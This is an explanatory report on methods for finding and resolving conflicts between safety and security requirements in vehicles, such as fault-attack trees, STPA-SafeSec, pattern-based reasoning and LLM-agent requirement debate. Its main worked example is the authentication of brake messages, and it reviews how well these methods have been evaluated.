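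A large language model could also make a first pass. *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models* (2026) lists conflicts among the relations that such software should find, and describes finding them as particularly useful when they are between functional and safety requirements. A model can process 30,000 pairs without fatigue, but if the requirements do not specify what happens to a message that fails its check, the model has to guess, as a person would. The team should also check a sample of the pairs that the model clears, because its output does not distinguish missed conflicts from harmless pairs.

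### Conflicts among three requirements

Even a complete set of cells can miss a conflict among three or more requirements, because each cell compares only two things. *The Concept of Order of Conflict in Requirements Engineering* (2016) proves mathematically that comparing requirements in pairs can miss such conflicts, and supports the proof with two case studies.

Suppose a brake request has to fit into the 8 bytes of one classic CAN message. The safety team needs 5 bytes for the request and its checksum. The security team needs 3 bytes for the authentication code and 1 byte for the freshness value. Any two of these fit, since the largest pair takes exactly 8 bytes, but all three take 9. Because the table compares requirements only in pairs, it would have no X marking this conflict.

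Checking every group of three is rarely practical, because a list of 350 requirements and measures contains about 7.1 million such groups, compared with about 61,000 pairs. For shared resources, teams can more easily add up the demand for bytes, milliseconds or processing time and compare it with what is available. TOMSAC's fifth synchronisation point is a good time to do this, because the teams then list all the requirements for each component.

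Addition does not help teams find logical conflicts. Suppose the brake ECU must act on every genuine request, ignore every forged one, and rely only on the authentication code to tell them apart. The ECU could meet the first two requirements by using better evidence than the code, the first and third by accepting every request, and the second and third by rejecting every request with a wrong code. But it cannot meet all three once noise damages the code of a genuine request.

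### Different people, different marks

Two teams with the same documents may fill in the same table differently. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) tested how much a HARA depends on who carries it out. They divided 12 functional safety experts into three groups and asked them to rate two events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The groups' first ratings ranged from ASIL A to ASIL C for a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and from ordinary quality management to ASIL B for unintended braking.

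Khastgir and colleagues then mixed the groups. For the collision, two of the new groups chose ASIL C and the third chose ordinary quality management. In the next round, the groups had written rules for severity and controllability, but they still gave three different ratings for each event. After another change of members, all three agreed on ASIL A for unintended braking but still differed on the collision. All the groups attributed the variation to their members' different perspectives.

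The experiment had only 12 participants and tested risk ratings rather than conflict tables. But marking a cell also requires judgement, and there are no rating classes like those in ISO 26262 to narrow the choice. Khastgir and colleagues considered it impractical for car companies to have a second team repeat the whole HARA. Safety and security engineers could check a conflict table with less work by marking the same 100 cells independently and discussing every difference. They would then also discuss cells that one team left blank, which a meeting about the X marks would probably skip.

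Engineers can compare requirements in this way before anyone has designed the system. *A Set of Heuristics to Support Early Identification of Conflicting Requirements* (Salado and Nilchiani) rates expert assessment as low in both effort and effectiveness, and model-based engineering as high in both.

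## How do models and automated reasoning find conflicts?

A conflict table shows only what engineers enter in it. In model-based methods, engineers describe the vehicle's parts, failures and attacks in a form that software can analyse, and the software calculates how they affect one another. Some of these methods detect conflicts, some only let engineers draw conflicts they already know about, and some calculate a combined risk without looking for conflicts.

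### Failures and attacks in one tree

A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to its causes. A failure spreads up through an AND gate only if every event below the gate happens, and through an OR gate if at least one does. Safety engineers have used fault trees since the early 1960s. Attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps in the same way, followed in the 1990s. An attack-fault tree combines the two, so it can represent accidents caused by a broken part, an attack or both.

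Suppose the event at the top of the tree is that a car brakes when it should not, or fails to brake when it should. This can happen if an attacker reaches the brake network and the brake ECU acts on a forged request. It can also happen if the car needs an emergency stop and the genuine request gets lost. The security team wants to add authentication, which stops most forgeries but also makes the ECU discard genuine requests whose codes noise has damaged. With invented probabilities for a car's lifetime, the tree gives these results:

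| | Without authentication | With authentication |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker reaches the brake network | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The ECU acts on the forged request | Always | 1 in 50 |
| Cars affected by an attack, per million | 1,000 | 20 |
| The car needs an emergency stop | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| The genuine request gets lost | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cars affected by a failure, per million | 5 | 50 |
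| Cars affected by either, per million | 1,005 | 70 |

An AND gate multiplies the probabilities below it if the events are independent. An OR gate adds them and subtracts the overlap, which is negligible here. Authentication makes attacks 50 times less likely to succeed but failures ten times more likely, so security and safety conflict. A team that looks only at the bottom row will miss this conflict, because the combined probability there falls by 93%.

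The bottom row also depends heavily on the probability of an attack. If attackers reach only one car in 100,000, the total is 15 without authentication and about 50 with it, so authentication more than triples the risk. The break-even point is about one car in 22,000, and few teams could estimate the probability that precisely. The result also depends on the calculation rule. Kolb and colleagues point out that an OR gate in an attack tree usually takes the highest probability below it instead of the sum, which would make the total with authentication 50 instead of 70.

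An engineer can show the conflict in the tree itself with a NOT gate. The event "the ECU discards messages with a wrong code" feeds the failure branch directly and the attack branch through the NOT gate, so either choice about the rule makes one branch more likely. Fault tree software can then list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. One contains the discard rule and a damaged code, and another contains a forged request and the absence of the discard rule. An engineer can find the conflict by noticing that the same rule is present in one set and absent from the other. Without a NOT gate or an equivalent, the two branches aren't connected and the software analyzes them separately.

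#### Adding time

Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMP) add time to such trees. A Markov process moves between states at random, at fixed average rates. In a BDMP, each event at the bottom of the tree has its own Markov process. A component switches between working and failed, and an attacker's step goes from idle to active to successful. Triggers set the order of events. For example, an attacker may start attacking the gateway only after breaking into the modem.

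If a step takes an attacker ten hours on average, the chance of success within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). That is 9.5% during a one-hour drive and 91% during a day in a car park. The software combines such processes to calculate the average time until the accident and its probability within a given period. It also lists the event sequences that lead to the accident, with the most likely first.

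Kriaa, Bouissou and colleagues (2014), in *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism*, begin with a simple example of conflicting safety and security requirements, a door that must open in a fire but keep out burglars. In the model, one event can happen only while the door is locked, and another only while it is unlocked. The calculation can help someone decide how often to lock the door, but it does not reveal the conflict, because the modeller has to build it in.

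Li and Hankin's larger example is an oil pipeline with two pressure sensors, plus a pump and a valve that must both shut off when the pressure is abnormal. The method ranks the risks that lead to an accident, whether they start with a fault or an attacker. This example mainly shows how safety depends on security. Li and Hankin got a conflict only after adding a patch that blocks a backup protective action.

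### Commands that are unsafe whatever their cause

Fault trees and attack trees trace an accident to parts that fail or are attacked, but a vehicle can also crash when every part works as its designers intended. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) therefore starts from commands. Analysts draw the controllers, the parts they control, and the commands and feedback between them. They then identify when it would be dangerous for each command to be missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration, before looking for causes.

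STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson introduced, extends the method to security, and STPA-SafeSec covers both disciplines in one analysis. For the brake request, part of the result might look like this:

| Unsafe command | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| No braking with an obstacle ahead | Noise damages the request | An attacker floods the network |
| Hard braking on a clear road | The lidar mistakes spray for an object | An attacker forges the request |
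| Braking ends before the car has stopped | The driving computer restarts | An attacker forges a release command |

Each row leads to a constraint, such as "the car brakes whenever there is an obstacle ahead". To block the forged request in the second row, the security team might then propose that the ECU discard messages with a wrong code. When the analysts review the causes again with this measure added, they should find that it is now a cause in the first row, because the ECU also discards damaged requests. The analysis therefore reveals a conflict when a measure that enforces one constraint causes the violation of another.

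Kolb and colleagues describe STPA-SafeSec as a manual process that requires knowledge of the system. It may reveal conflicts, but no software reports them. Its advantage is that it covers accidents in which no component is faulty. In their example, somebody turns the lock while a door is open. The door then cannot close, so anyone can walk in, even though both the lock and the door work.

Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, describe a method by Pereira and colleagues that combines STPA with a US guide to security risk and automatically detects conflicts between pairs of safety and security constraints. Pekaric and colleagues object that it requires engineers to know the main risks at design time, which takes a deep understanding of the system. Like the matrix methods, it also compares only two constraints at a time, so it can miss conflicts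 among three.

### Rules about firewalls and backups

Engineers often solve recurring problems with architecture patterns, standard arrangements such as a firewall or a duplicated computer. Handbooks describe each pattern's side effects in ordinary language, so someone has to remember them. In *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018), Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess proposed that software should identify where safety and security arguments contradict each other. In *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2021), Dantas and Nigam implemented part of this in a program called SafSecPat.

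Engineers enter the components, their connections, the hazards and the faults that could cause them. SafSecPat applies general rules to these facts and derives new ones. One of its rules, in words, says that a faulty firewall can cause a hazard if three conditions hold:

1. The firewall sits between components A and B.
2. B depends on signals from A.
3. A failure of B can lead to that hazard.

In the braking chain, A could be the driving computer and B the brake ECU. The program would flag a firewall between them because it might block a genuine brake request. It would not flag the same firewall between the modem and the entertainment system. Engineers cannot get this distinction for a particular vehicle from a handbook, because the side effect depends on where they put the firewall.

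Another rule works in the opposite direction. A fault detector that monitors a critical component is a new target, because an attacker who disables it can let faults through. SafSecPat classifies this as a potential threat, which becomes an actual threat only if a path connects the detector to an interface that outsiders can reach, such as Bluetooth or the diagnostic port.

#### The headlamp example

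Dantas and Nigam tried SafSecPat on a headlamp system from ISO/SAE 21434. The most serious hazard, rated ASIL C, is the lights going out during a drive at night. To prevent it, SafSecPat recommended two pairs of computers for the unit that controls the lights, each pair with its own fault detector. It also recommended a monitor for the camera that detects oncoming cars. It placed a firewall between the vehicle's gateway and the light controller's CAN bus to protect against attacks.

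The program then derived the side effects. An attacker could not reach the camera's monitor from outside, so it remained only a potential threat. An attacker could reach the fault detectors for the light controller, but the same firewall could protect them. A fault in the firewall could spread to the light controller, for example during a software update over Bluetooth. Dantas and Nigam judged that this might do no harm, because the headlamps work without the components on the other side of the firewall.

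SafSecPat finds possible side effects, but people must decide whether they are acceptable. It also produces false alarms, because it ignores encryption and assumes that an attacker who reaches a component can misuse everything that component sends. The engineers may respond to a warning by adding another pattern, such as a second firewall from a different team, which has its own side effects. The safety and security engineers repeat the process until they agree.

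The white paper by Nigam and colleagues also uses such reasoning to find measures that a design no longer needs. In their example, a message authentication code makes a checksum unnecessary because it also detects corrupted messages. Removing the checksum saves a few bytes, but it can make the conflict over damaged brake requests worse. Noise usually causes both checks to fail, whereas a simple forgery passes the checksum and fails only the authentication code. An ECU with both can therefore better guess the cause, although an attacker could corrupt the checksum on purpose.

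Engineers can also query a logical model. Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, suggest checking whether a new countermeasure affects a safety assumption, for instance by adding delay. The software can detect this effect only if the model includes both the assumption and the delay.

### Checking the design itself

Many manufacturers model their designs before building them, often in SysML, a graphical language for systems engineering. SysML-Sec extends SysML to cover security. *Améliorer la sécurité et la sûreté de fonctionnement par l'ingénierie de système* (Apvrille and Roudier, 2015) describes how engineers use SysML-Sec with the open-source program TTool to assess safety and security from one set of diagrams. The model covers the tasks, the processors and buses that carry them out, and the encryption of each channel, including how much computing it requires.

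TTool passes the safety requirements to one checking program and the security requirements to another. The first looks for a sequence of events that leads to a forbidden state. The second looks for a way to break a security requirement, such as reading a confidential message on an unprotected bus. If it finds one, it outputs a step-by-step trace of the attack.

A conflict shows up when a design change makes one check pass and another fail. Suppose a chain from lidar to brakes takes at most 97 milliseconds and the limit is 100. The design meets its deadline but fails a confidentiality check because the data isn't encrypted. If encryption adds 5 milliseconds, the design passes that check, but the worst case rises to 102 milliseconds and misses the deadline. Since each check runs separately, an engineer has to notice that fixing one problem created the other. Kolb and colleagues say that SysML-Sec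 offers no way to model or analyse the interaction directly.

#### Fault trees generated from message diagrams

Drawing a combined tree by hand takes time, and the tree can quickly become outdated as the design changes. In *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*, Fockel, Schubert and colleagues (2022) generate the tree from modal sequence diagrams, which show the messages between software components and mark which ones must follow. The researchers, from the Fraunhofer institute IEM and BMW, applied the method to a system that drives a car on the highway and returns control to the driver at the exit.

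The system determines its position in two ways, by GPS and by matching what its sensors detect to a map. If the two positions are too far apart, a plausibility check fails. Engineers add the known hazards and threats to the design, and the software generates a tree with four kinds of failure: a missing message, an unexpected message, a wrong value and a software crash. Blocking a connection causes a missing message, and tampering with it causes a wrong value or an unexpected message. The plausibility check becomes an AND gate, because one wrong position alone should not pass the check.

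The analysis found two minimal cut sets for a missing or wrong driving path. One combines tampered GPS data with a wrong sensor value. The other contains only an attack that blocks the map data, so that attack can cause the failure without a fault. The software also traces each event back to the part of the design it came from, which helps engineers decide where to add protection.

These results show where attacks can lead to hazards, but they do not identify conflicting requirements. To find these, the engineers add a measure, generate the tree again and look for new ways the hazard could occur. The larger of two test models had 19 components and 43 diagrams, and produced 12 minimal cut sets. Both analyses together took less than four seconds, so engineers can repeat them quickly.

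The generated tree can still miss a conflict. In Fockel and colleagues' diagram, a failed plausibility check ends the sequence, so the component does not send its result. An attacker could stop the component from sending its result by tampering only with the GPS data so that the check fails. The tree for this diagram attributes a missing result only to a missing first input or a component crash. Someone would have to draw another diagram to specify what happens after a failed check.

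### Drawing a conflict and detecting one

In their 2021 survey, Kolb and colleagues compared 14 formalisms, or modelling languages, for safety and security. They asked whether each could express the four relations between requirements: conflict, dependency, reinforcement and independence. Only five could express all four.

| Formalism | How it can express a conflict |
|---|---|
| Attack-fault trees | Two events, each of which rules out the other |
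| BDMP | Two events that need opposite states of one component |
| Bayesian networks | One condition that raises one probability and lowers another |
| Alloy, Event-B | Logical statements that cannot all be true |
| Component fault trees | A NOT gate |
| State/event fault trees | A component that can be in only one state at a time |
| Fault trees refined by attack trees, and three related methods | Only if somebody adds a NOT gate |
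| STAMP (the basis of STPA), SysML, AADL | No direct way |

The first five formalisms, in the top four rows, can express all four relations. None of the 14 has a construct specifically for conflicts, and none introduced a measure of how strongly safety and security affect each other. The published examples were also small, with at most 24 gates in a tree, whereas there are many large case studies of safety alone and of security alone.

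Kolb and colleagues surveyed whether engineers can express conflicts, not whether software can discover them. In a Bayesian network, for example, an engineer enters one probability of being trapped if the door is locked and another if it is not, and does the same for burglary. The engineer therefore enters the conflict along with the probabilities. In Alloy, an engineer can write the safety and security requirements separately and have the software search for a situation that violates one of them. If every change that satisfies one requirement violates the other, the engineer has found a conflict that nobody entered. Kolb and colleagues did not count this as expressing a conflict, although for a team with hundreds of requirements it is probably more useful than being able to express conflicts they already know about.

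Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille (2020) concluded in *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* that no method clearly stood out. Of the 95 relevant papers they found from 1992 to 2018, 23 used formal methods such as Alloy, seven used STAMP or a variant of STPA, and five used SysML or a related language.

### Newer models of joint risk

Some recent work treats safety and security together without looking for conflicts. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, calculate the probability that a connected vehicle suffers both a hardware failure and a successful attack by a given time. They use a copula, a function that combines two separate probabilities into a joint one:

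*P*(*t*) = *C*(*F*ₛ(*t*), *F*ₐ(*t*))

Here *F*ₛ is the probability of a hardware failure by time *t*, *F*ₐ is the probability of a successful attack, and *C* is the copula. A parameter in *C* sets how strongly the two events depend on each other. In one simulated case, the joint probability rose from 6.1% without dependence to 10.4% at the strongest positive dependence tested.

The direction of this effect follows from the mathematics, but the percentages are doubtful. With the hardware values given for that case, the formula gives a hardware failure probability of about 0.09%, so the probability of a hardware failure occurring together with another event cannot be higher than that. The dependence parameter is also assumed rather than measured in real vehicles.

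Li and colleagues' model contains no requirements, so it cannot detect a conflict between them. They prove, for example, that patching earlier lowers the joint probability, but they hold the probability of a safety failure constant. The model therefore leaves out the main reason a safety team might want to delay a patch, which is that it could introduce a fault in the brakes.

The SAFT-GT toolchain by Pekaric and colleagues is closer to practical use. It generates attack-fault trees for systems that reconfigure themselves while running, such as a drone that can abandon its mission and fly home. Safety experts write the fault trees. The software examines the drone's components and data flows, searches public databases for known vulnerabilities, and adds the matching attacks to the trees. A checking program then calculates the mean time to failure.

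In the test, the first run took about 15 minutes, mostly to search the databases. After that, generating and checking a tree took between 13 and 25 seconds. The system can repeat these steps when it changes its configuration and use the result to choose the next configuration.

SAFT-GT measures joint risk, so it can miss conflicts. If a security measure shortened the mean time to failure, a team could suspect a conflict. But if the measure's security benefit outweighed its harm to safety, the mean time to failure would increase and the conflict would be hidden, as in the braking tree's total. Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that combining the probabilities of random faults and deliberate attacks is controversial, and recommend using the result only to compare configurations. The automatic search also covers only published vulnerabilities, so the tree omits unreported attacks.

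### Facts that nobody put in the model

SafSecPat makes a closed-world assumption, which means it treats a fact as false unless somebody has entered it or a rule derives it. If nobody has entered that the brake ECU depends on the driving computer, the program reports no danger from a firewall between them, just as it would for a harmless firewall.

Li and Hankin's program makes gaps more visible. It rates each state of the system as safe, unsafe or unspecified, and does the same for security. Of the nine possible combinations, two are conflicts and five contain at least one "unspecified". A team can then fill in what is missing from those five. But the program can only mark gaps in states that the model can describe, so it will not mark the weather as unspecified if the model has no term for it.

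Models also miss conflicts that depend on anything they leave out. A model of the vehicle's computers may confirm that the car always reaches a stop after an attack, but it cannot show that the stopped car blocks an ambulance unless it includes the road. If a model leaves out the time needed to check an authentication code, it cannot show that the check causes a missed deadline. Engineers could add these details, but larger models take longer to build and analyse. SafSecPat needed about ten minutes for an industrial example with only eight faults. That is acceptable during development, but a whole vehicle may take too long.

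Analysts can find omissions by keeping a list of assumptions with each result and showing it to people who work with the vehicle in other ways, such as mechanics, rescuers and remote operators. Language models, including the agents researchers have tried using to negotiate requirements, could suggest more omissions, but someone would have to check each one.

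## How is a conflict resolved once it is found?

A team that has found a conflict can respond in four ways. It should usually try them in this order, because each step down the list tends to leave more risk in the vehicle:

1. Change the architecture so that the vehicle can meet both requirements.
2. Weaken one requirement, but only in stated conditions.
3. Favour one requirement and add another layer of protection for the other.
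4. Choose one requirement by priority and record the risk that remains.

A change to the architecture can be as simple as adding an inside handle that opens a locked door, or hardware that checks authentication codes fast enough to meet every deadline. Nigam and colleagues warn that companies often bring safety and security together only late in development, when fewer solutions remain.

They also show how to weaken a requirement, using an emergency door with an electronic lock. The safety rule unlocks the door if a detector reports a fire, and the security rule locks it if nobody has authenticated. A logic program found that the rules contradict each other only when there is a fire and nobody has authenticated. The team can rewrite the security rule to lock the door only if nobody has authenticated and there is no fire, then run the program again to confirm that the contradiction is gone.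 Intruders can then enter during a fire or by triggering the detector, so such an exception works best if its condition is rare and hard to fake.

*Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* proposes adding layers of protection to compensate for whichever of the two is not favoured. It assumes that no system can be completely safe or completely secure. Safety engineers already work in layers. They can remove the cause of a hazard, keep the cause from leading to the hazard, make the hazard less likely to end in an accident, or make the accident less severe. A team that favours security can use these layers to make up for the lost safety. If it favours safety, it can add layers that slow an attacker down, so that less damage occurs before somebody notices the attack.

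Choosing by priority comes last because one of the requirements then goes unmet.

### Five designs for a doubtful brake request

The matrix that Sabaliauskaite and colleagues propose revealed one clear conflict in the braking chain, between the requirement to discard messages that fail authentication and the requirement never to lose a brake request.

Suppose a manufacturer has one million cars on the road. Each drives 300 hours a year and makes one emergency stop. About 3,000 times a year, the freshness counters in one of the cars drift apart, and every genuine brake message then fails its check for an hour on average. One emergency stop in 100,000 falls within such an hour, which makes ten a year. Suppose also that every missed emergency stop ends in a collision, as does one needless hard stop in 1,000. All these figures are invented, but they allow a comparison:

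| Design | What the ECU does with a wrong code | Collisions a year from faults | What an intruder on the brake network can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | Waits for a valid message | 10 | Nothing without the key |
| Obey | Brakes as requested | 0 | Brake hard at any moment |
| Timeout | Discards the message, and stops the car after 100 milliseconds without a valid one | 3 | Nothing without the key |
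| Cap | Brakes at up to 2 m/s², or fully if its own radar detects an obstacle | 1 | Brake lightly at any moment, or hard by also deceiving the radar |
| Two lines | Uses the copy of the request that arrives on a second line | 0.1 | Nothing without one of the two keys |

The timeout causes 3,000 needless stops a year and therefore three collisions. The timeout assumes that the driving computer sends a message every 20 milliseconds, even when the car has no reason to brake. The figure for the cap assumes that the radar misses one obstacle in ten, and the figure for two lines assumes that one fault in 100 affects both. The last column covers only forged requests. An intruder might also stop the driving computer from sending messages, but the team has to plan for that attack whichever design it chooses.

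The team can rule out the discard design because the timeout protects equally well against forgery and leads to fewer collisions. It can also rule out the obey design, which doesn't meet the security requirement because anyone who reached the brake network could make the car brake hard with a lorry close behind.

If the manufacturer can afford a second line, that design causes fewer collisions than either the timeout or the cap. It protects against forged requests about as well as the timeout, and better than the cap. The two lines need separate counters and power supplies, since the failure of a shared part could disable both. But cars already on the road may have the radar and no second line. For those cars, the manufacturer has to choose between the timeout and the cap, which takes judgement because the cap avoids two collisions a year but lets an intruder slow the car at will.

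Extra layers can bring the timeout's collision rate closer to the cap. The ECU could try to resynchronise the counters after the first failed message, which would prevent many needless stops. It could also brake at only 3 m/s² and switch on the hazard lights to give drivers behind more time to react. The car would then take almost five seconds to stop from 50 km/h, but across the whole fleet a real emergency would fall within those seconds only about once in 70 years. If the two layers together halved the collisions, the timeout would cause 1.5 a year, 0.5 above the cap.

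### Why the remaining choice is hard

The table has numbers for faults and descriptions for attacks, so the team cannot add up the two columns. The ratings from a real HARA and TARA would not help much. Failing to brake might be rated ASIL D, and a forged brake request might have a risk value of 4, but neither standard defines how a D compares with a 4. Companies also choose their own tables for risk values, so a manufacturer may assign a 3 to a risk that its supplier rates as a 4.

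Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, found no widely accepted definition of risk that covers both disciplines. Safety engineers usually combine severity and likelihood, whereas security engineers also consider factors such as the attacker's motivation. In later slides, Johnson (2021) calls combining the two "comparing apples and oranges". Johnson and Kelly reject a single score for both because it would discard too much information about uncertainty. They think likelihood is better used in sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a conclusion depends on a guess.

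Nigam and colleagues measure confidence in the safety argument instead of using a common risk scale. They divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In their example, these start at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and security has a weight of 2. If nobody has assessed security, they divide belief and disbelief by 3 (1 plus the weight) and add the amount removed to uncertainty, which rises to 0.70. In the same way, belief rises to 0.90 if the security risk is assessed as acceptable, and disbelief rises to about 0.73 if it is assessed as unacceptable.

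This is a good way to show that a safety argument is incomplete without a security assessment. But a favourable assessment cuts disbelief from 0.20 to 0.07 even if the original doubts were about worn brakes that nobody has fixed. The method also treats every unacceptable risk alike, so the team could not use it to choose between the timeout and the cap.

The likelihood of an attack also changes after the team has chosen a resolution. According to *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, it depends on whether the public knows about a weakness, whether a patch is available and the time of day, so past data is a poor guide and a reasonable choice can later become a bad one.

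Finally, a single attack can reach many cars at once. In *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, Thomas (2015) argues that safety analysts cannot assume the events that trigger failures are independent if there is a credible threat of a cyber-attack. In the example, counters drift apart in about eight cars a day, in different places, but an intruder who gets in through the manufacturer's mobile data connection could send the same forged request to every car in the same second.

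### Does safety always come first?

A simple rule would avoid these difficulties by giving safety priority whenever it conflicts with security. The best argument for it is that a company can replace a stolen car or pay for a data leak, but it cannot undo a death. The rule also makes it harder for managers to trade injuries against money. Johnson and Kelly note that safety is often non-negotiable and that harm is fairly clear in safety, while in security it depends more on whose perspective one takes. The rule gives a sensible result for door locks after a crash, when a life is at stake and locked doors usually protect only property.

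The best objection is that attacks also injure people. In the braking example, a safety team that considered only faults would choose the obey design, because it causes no collisions and the timeout causes three a year. But an intruder who reached the whole fleet through the cars' modems could make every car on the road brake hard at once. If a tenth of the fleet, or 100,000 cars, were on the road and one in 100 was hit from behind, there would be 1,000 collisions within seconds.

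At three collisions a year, the obey design is safer than the timeout only if such an attack happens less than once in 333 years. If one car in 1,000 is hit instead of one in 100, the threshold is once in 33 years. No manufacturer has good evidence that such an attack is that rare. The calculation assumes that the intruder does not have the key. Somebody who took over the driving computer could send valid requests, and none of the five designs would stop them.

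The size of the fleet does not change the break-even point, because the numbers of collisions caused by faults and by the attack both grow in proportion to it. But a larger fleet is a more attractive target, so the attack becomes more likely. Faults also emerge gradually, so the manufacturer may be able to recall the cars after the first few collisions, whereas an attack on the whole fleet gives no such warning.

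A better rule is to protect people first, whether the danger comes from a fault or an attacker. Under this rule, the doors should still unlock after a crash. In the braking example, the rule excludes the obey design for any plausible rate of attack, but it does not settle the choice between the timeout and the cap. The cap avoids two collisions a year, so it would take 25 years to offset an attack that made the whole fleet brake lightly and caused 50 collisions. Reasonable engineers could disagree about whether to expect such an attack sooner than that.

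### Who decides, and what they write down

Neither the safety team nor the security team should settle a conflict alone. Johnson and Kelly argue that a specialist in one discipline is unlikely to have the oversight or authority to judge effects in the other, and may be overconfident about a safety argument because they know little about security. A majority vote would be unfair because safety teams tend to be larger. Someone who is responsible for the whole vehicle and controls the budget, such as its chief engineer, should decide after hearing both teams.

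Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) aims to give such a person the information they need. The safety and security teams work separately, and each builds its own assurance case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Both cases follow the same principles. For example, requirements must keep their original intent as engineers refine them, and the team's confidence must match the software's contribution to the overall risk. The teams exchange information at synchronisation points and link related items in the two cases. If the security team changes its entry for a weakness, the linked hazards need updating too. In the braking example, the links would lead engineers from news of a published attack tool directly to the hazard "the car brakes hard without cause" and to the decision that depends on it.

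Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), develops SSAF and identifies unclear responsibilities and weak procedures for accepting risk as barriers to joint work. It evaluates SSAF only partially, with cases that include an insulin pump, and finds that the framework has "some utility" in linking the two disciplines and revealing organisational gaps. *Security Informed Safety* (SISWG, 2025), guidance from a working group of the British Safety Critical Systems Club, uses SSAF to structure a joint assurance case. The group's web page, *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, describes guidance on evaluating risks where safety and security meet as still in development.

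Sometimes the people who find a conflict cannot resolve it. A brake supplier, for instance, cannot add a second line to the manufacturer's network. Dstl's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), from the UK's defence research laboratory, recommends a set procedure for passing on requirements that fall outside a project's scope. In the trial behind this advice, a team working on an app to track drone deliveries wrote a requirement that the drone detect false GPS signals. Such a requirement can easily get lost if nobody passes it to the people who build the drone.

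CRAF's table for rating alternatives can supply part of the record of a decision. For the brake request, the full record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Conflict | The ECU discards messages with a wrong code, but a brake request must never be lost |
| Alternatives | Discard and obey ruled out; cap rejected because intruders could slow the car; no second line in existing cars |
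| Decision | Timeout, with resynchronisation, gentle braking and hazard lights |
| Assumptions | Counters drift apart 3,000 times a year; the extra layers halve the collisions |
| Remaining risk | 1.5 collisions a year; an intruder who silences the driving computer can stop the car |
| Accepted by | The chief engineer, after hearing both teams |
| Reopen if | Counters drift apart more than 5,000 times a year, or somebody publishes a tool that silences the driving computer |

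The "reopen" entry matters because the likelihood of an attack changes. The record is also useful to an attacker. Johnson and Kelly point out that a transparent safety argument can serve as a blueprint of a system's weaknesses, and SSAF includes steps to restrict who sees what. A workshop, unlike an assessor, does not need the whole record.

### Language models that argue over requirements

Recording why a team rejected each alternative takes time, and some researchers have tried to automate both the argument and the record. Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, assign five language-model agents to different concerns: safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, and legal and ethical responsibility. The system then works as follows:

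1. Each agent writes requirements for the same project without seeing the others' work.
2. Software picks out pairs with similar wording, and a language model labels each pair as redundant, competing for a resource or logically incompatible.
3. The agents debate the conflicts in up to three rounds of proposals, objections and revisions.
4. The software draws a graph that shows which statements attack which others, and calculates which to accept.

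The last step uses computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation. In its cautious form, the calculation first accepts every statement that nothing attacks. It then adds any statement whose attackers are all attacked by statements already accepted, and repeats this until nothing changes.

One test case is the perception system of an automated vehicle. The safety agent requested up to 500 milliseconds to check the combined sensor data over two channels. The efficiency agent objected that the vehicle plans its movements in a 30-millisecond cycle. After three rounds, they agreed on a fast path that takes at most 30 milliseconds and covers at least 99% of cases, a thorough check of up to 500 milliseconds that runs in parallel, and a fallback so that planning can continue. This solution changes the architecture. A compromise on a single time limit, such as 100 milliseconds, would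 have been too slow for the planning cycle and too short for the full check.

The calculation on the graph has the odd side effect of accepting the original 500-millisecond proposal again. The first revision attacked that proposal, but the final revision attacked the first, and nothing in the final agreement attacks the original directly. Cheng and colleagues explain this in their text and merge the old proposal into the new one at a later stage, but their diagram leaves the old proposal out of the accepted set. An auditor who saw only the calculated result might think the vehicle had to meet both versions.

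The conflict in this example is between safety and efficiency, and the security agent took no part in the exchange. Considering security could change the assessment of the result. If the car acts on the fast path while the thorough check is still running, a forged obstacle could cause half a second of full braking before the check rejects it, slowing a car at 110 km/h by about 14 km/h.

Cheng and colleagues tested ArgRE on five projects, only one of which, the perception system, involved a vehicle. Three independent raters scored how well the output justified each requirement, from 1 to 5. ArgRE averaged 4.32, compared with 3.07 for a version that merged requirements without the argument graph. However, the raters saw the graph and its explanations for ArgRE but only a list of requirements for the other version, so a higher score for justification was to be expected. The raters also agreed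 only weakly, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

ArgRE could trace only 41% of accepted requirements back to their origin, and only 19% in the vehicle project. Its requirements covered 85% of the applicable clauses in standards, compared with 98% without the argument graph. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the calculation dropping proposals after an agent revised them. If a revision left out a detail that a clause required, the clause was left uncovered.

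All the tests used one small language model from 2024, so newer models might produce better arguments. More importantly, no automotive expert checked whether the accepted requirements were right. To see which objections a decision depends on, an engineer can delete one from the graph and recalculate the result in under a second. But the calculation uses only the attacks between arguments, so it would treat an objection about three collisions a year the same as one about a thousand.

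## How well do these methods work in practice?

No published study seems to show that manufacturers who use one of these methods build vehicles with fewer conflicts. In most evaluations, researchers apply their own method to an example and ask a few experts for their opinion.

### What the methods cover

Kavallieratos and colleagues (2020), in *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*, reviewed 68 methods for joint safety and security work, most of which appeared after 2013. Among other things, they checked whether each method helps engineers identify and study conflicts, and whether it comes with software:

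| | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with conflicts | 16 | 3 | 49 |
| Has a software tool | 20 | 7 | 41 |

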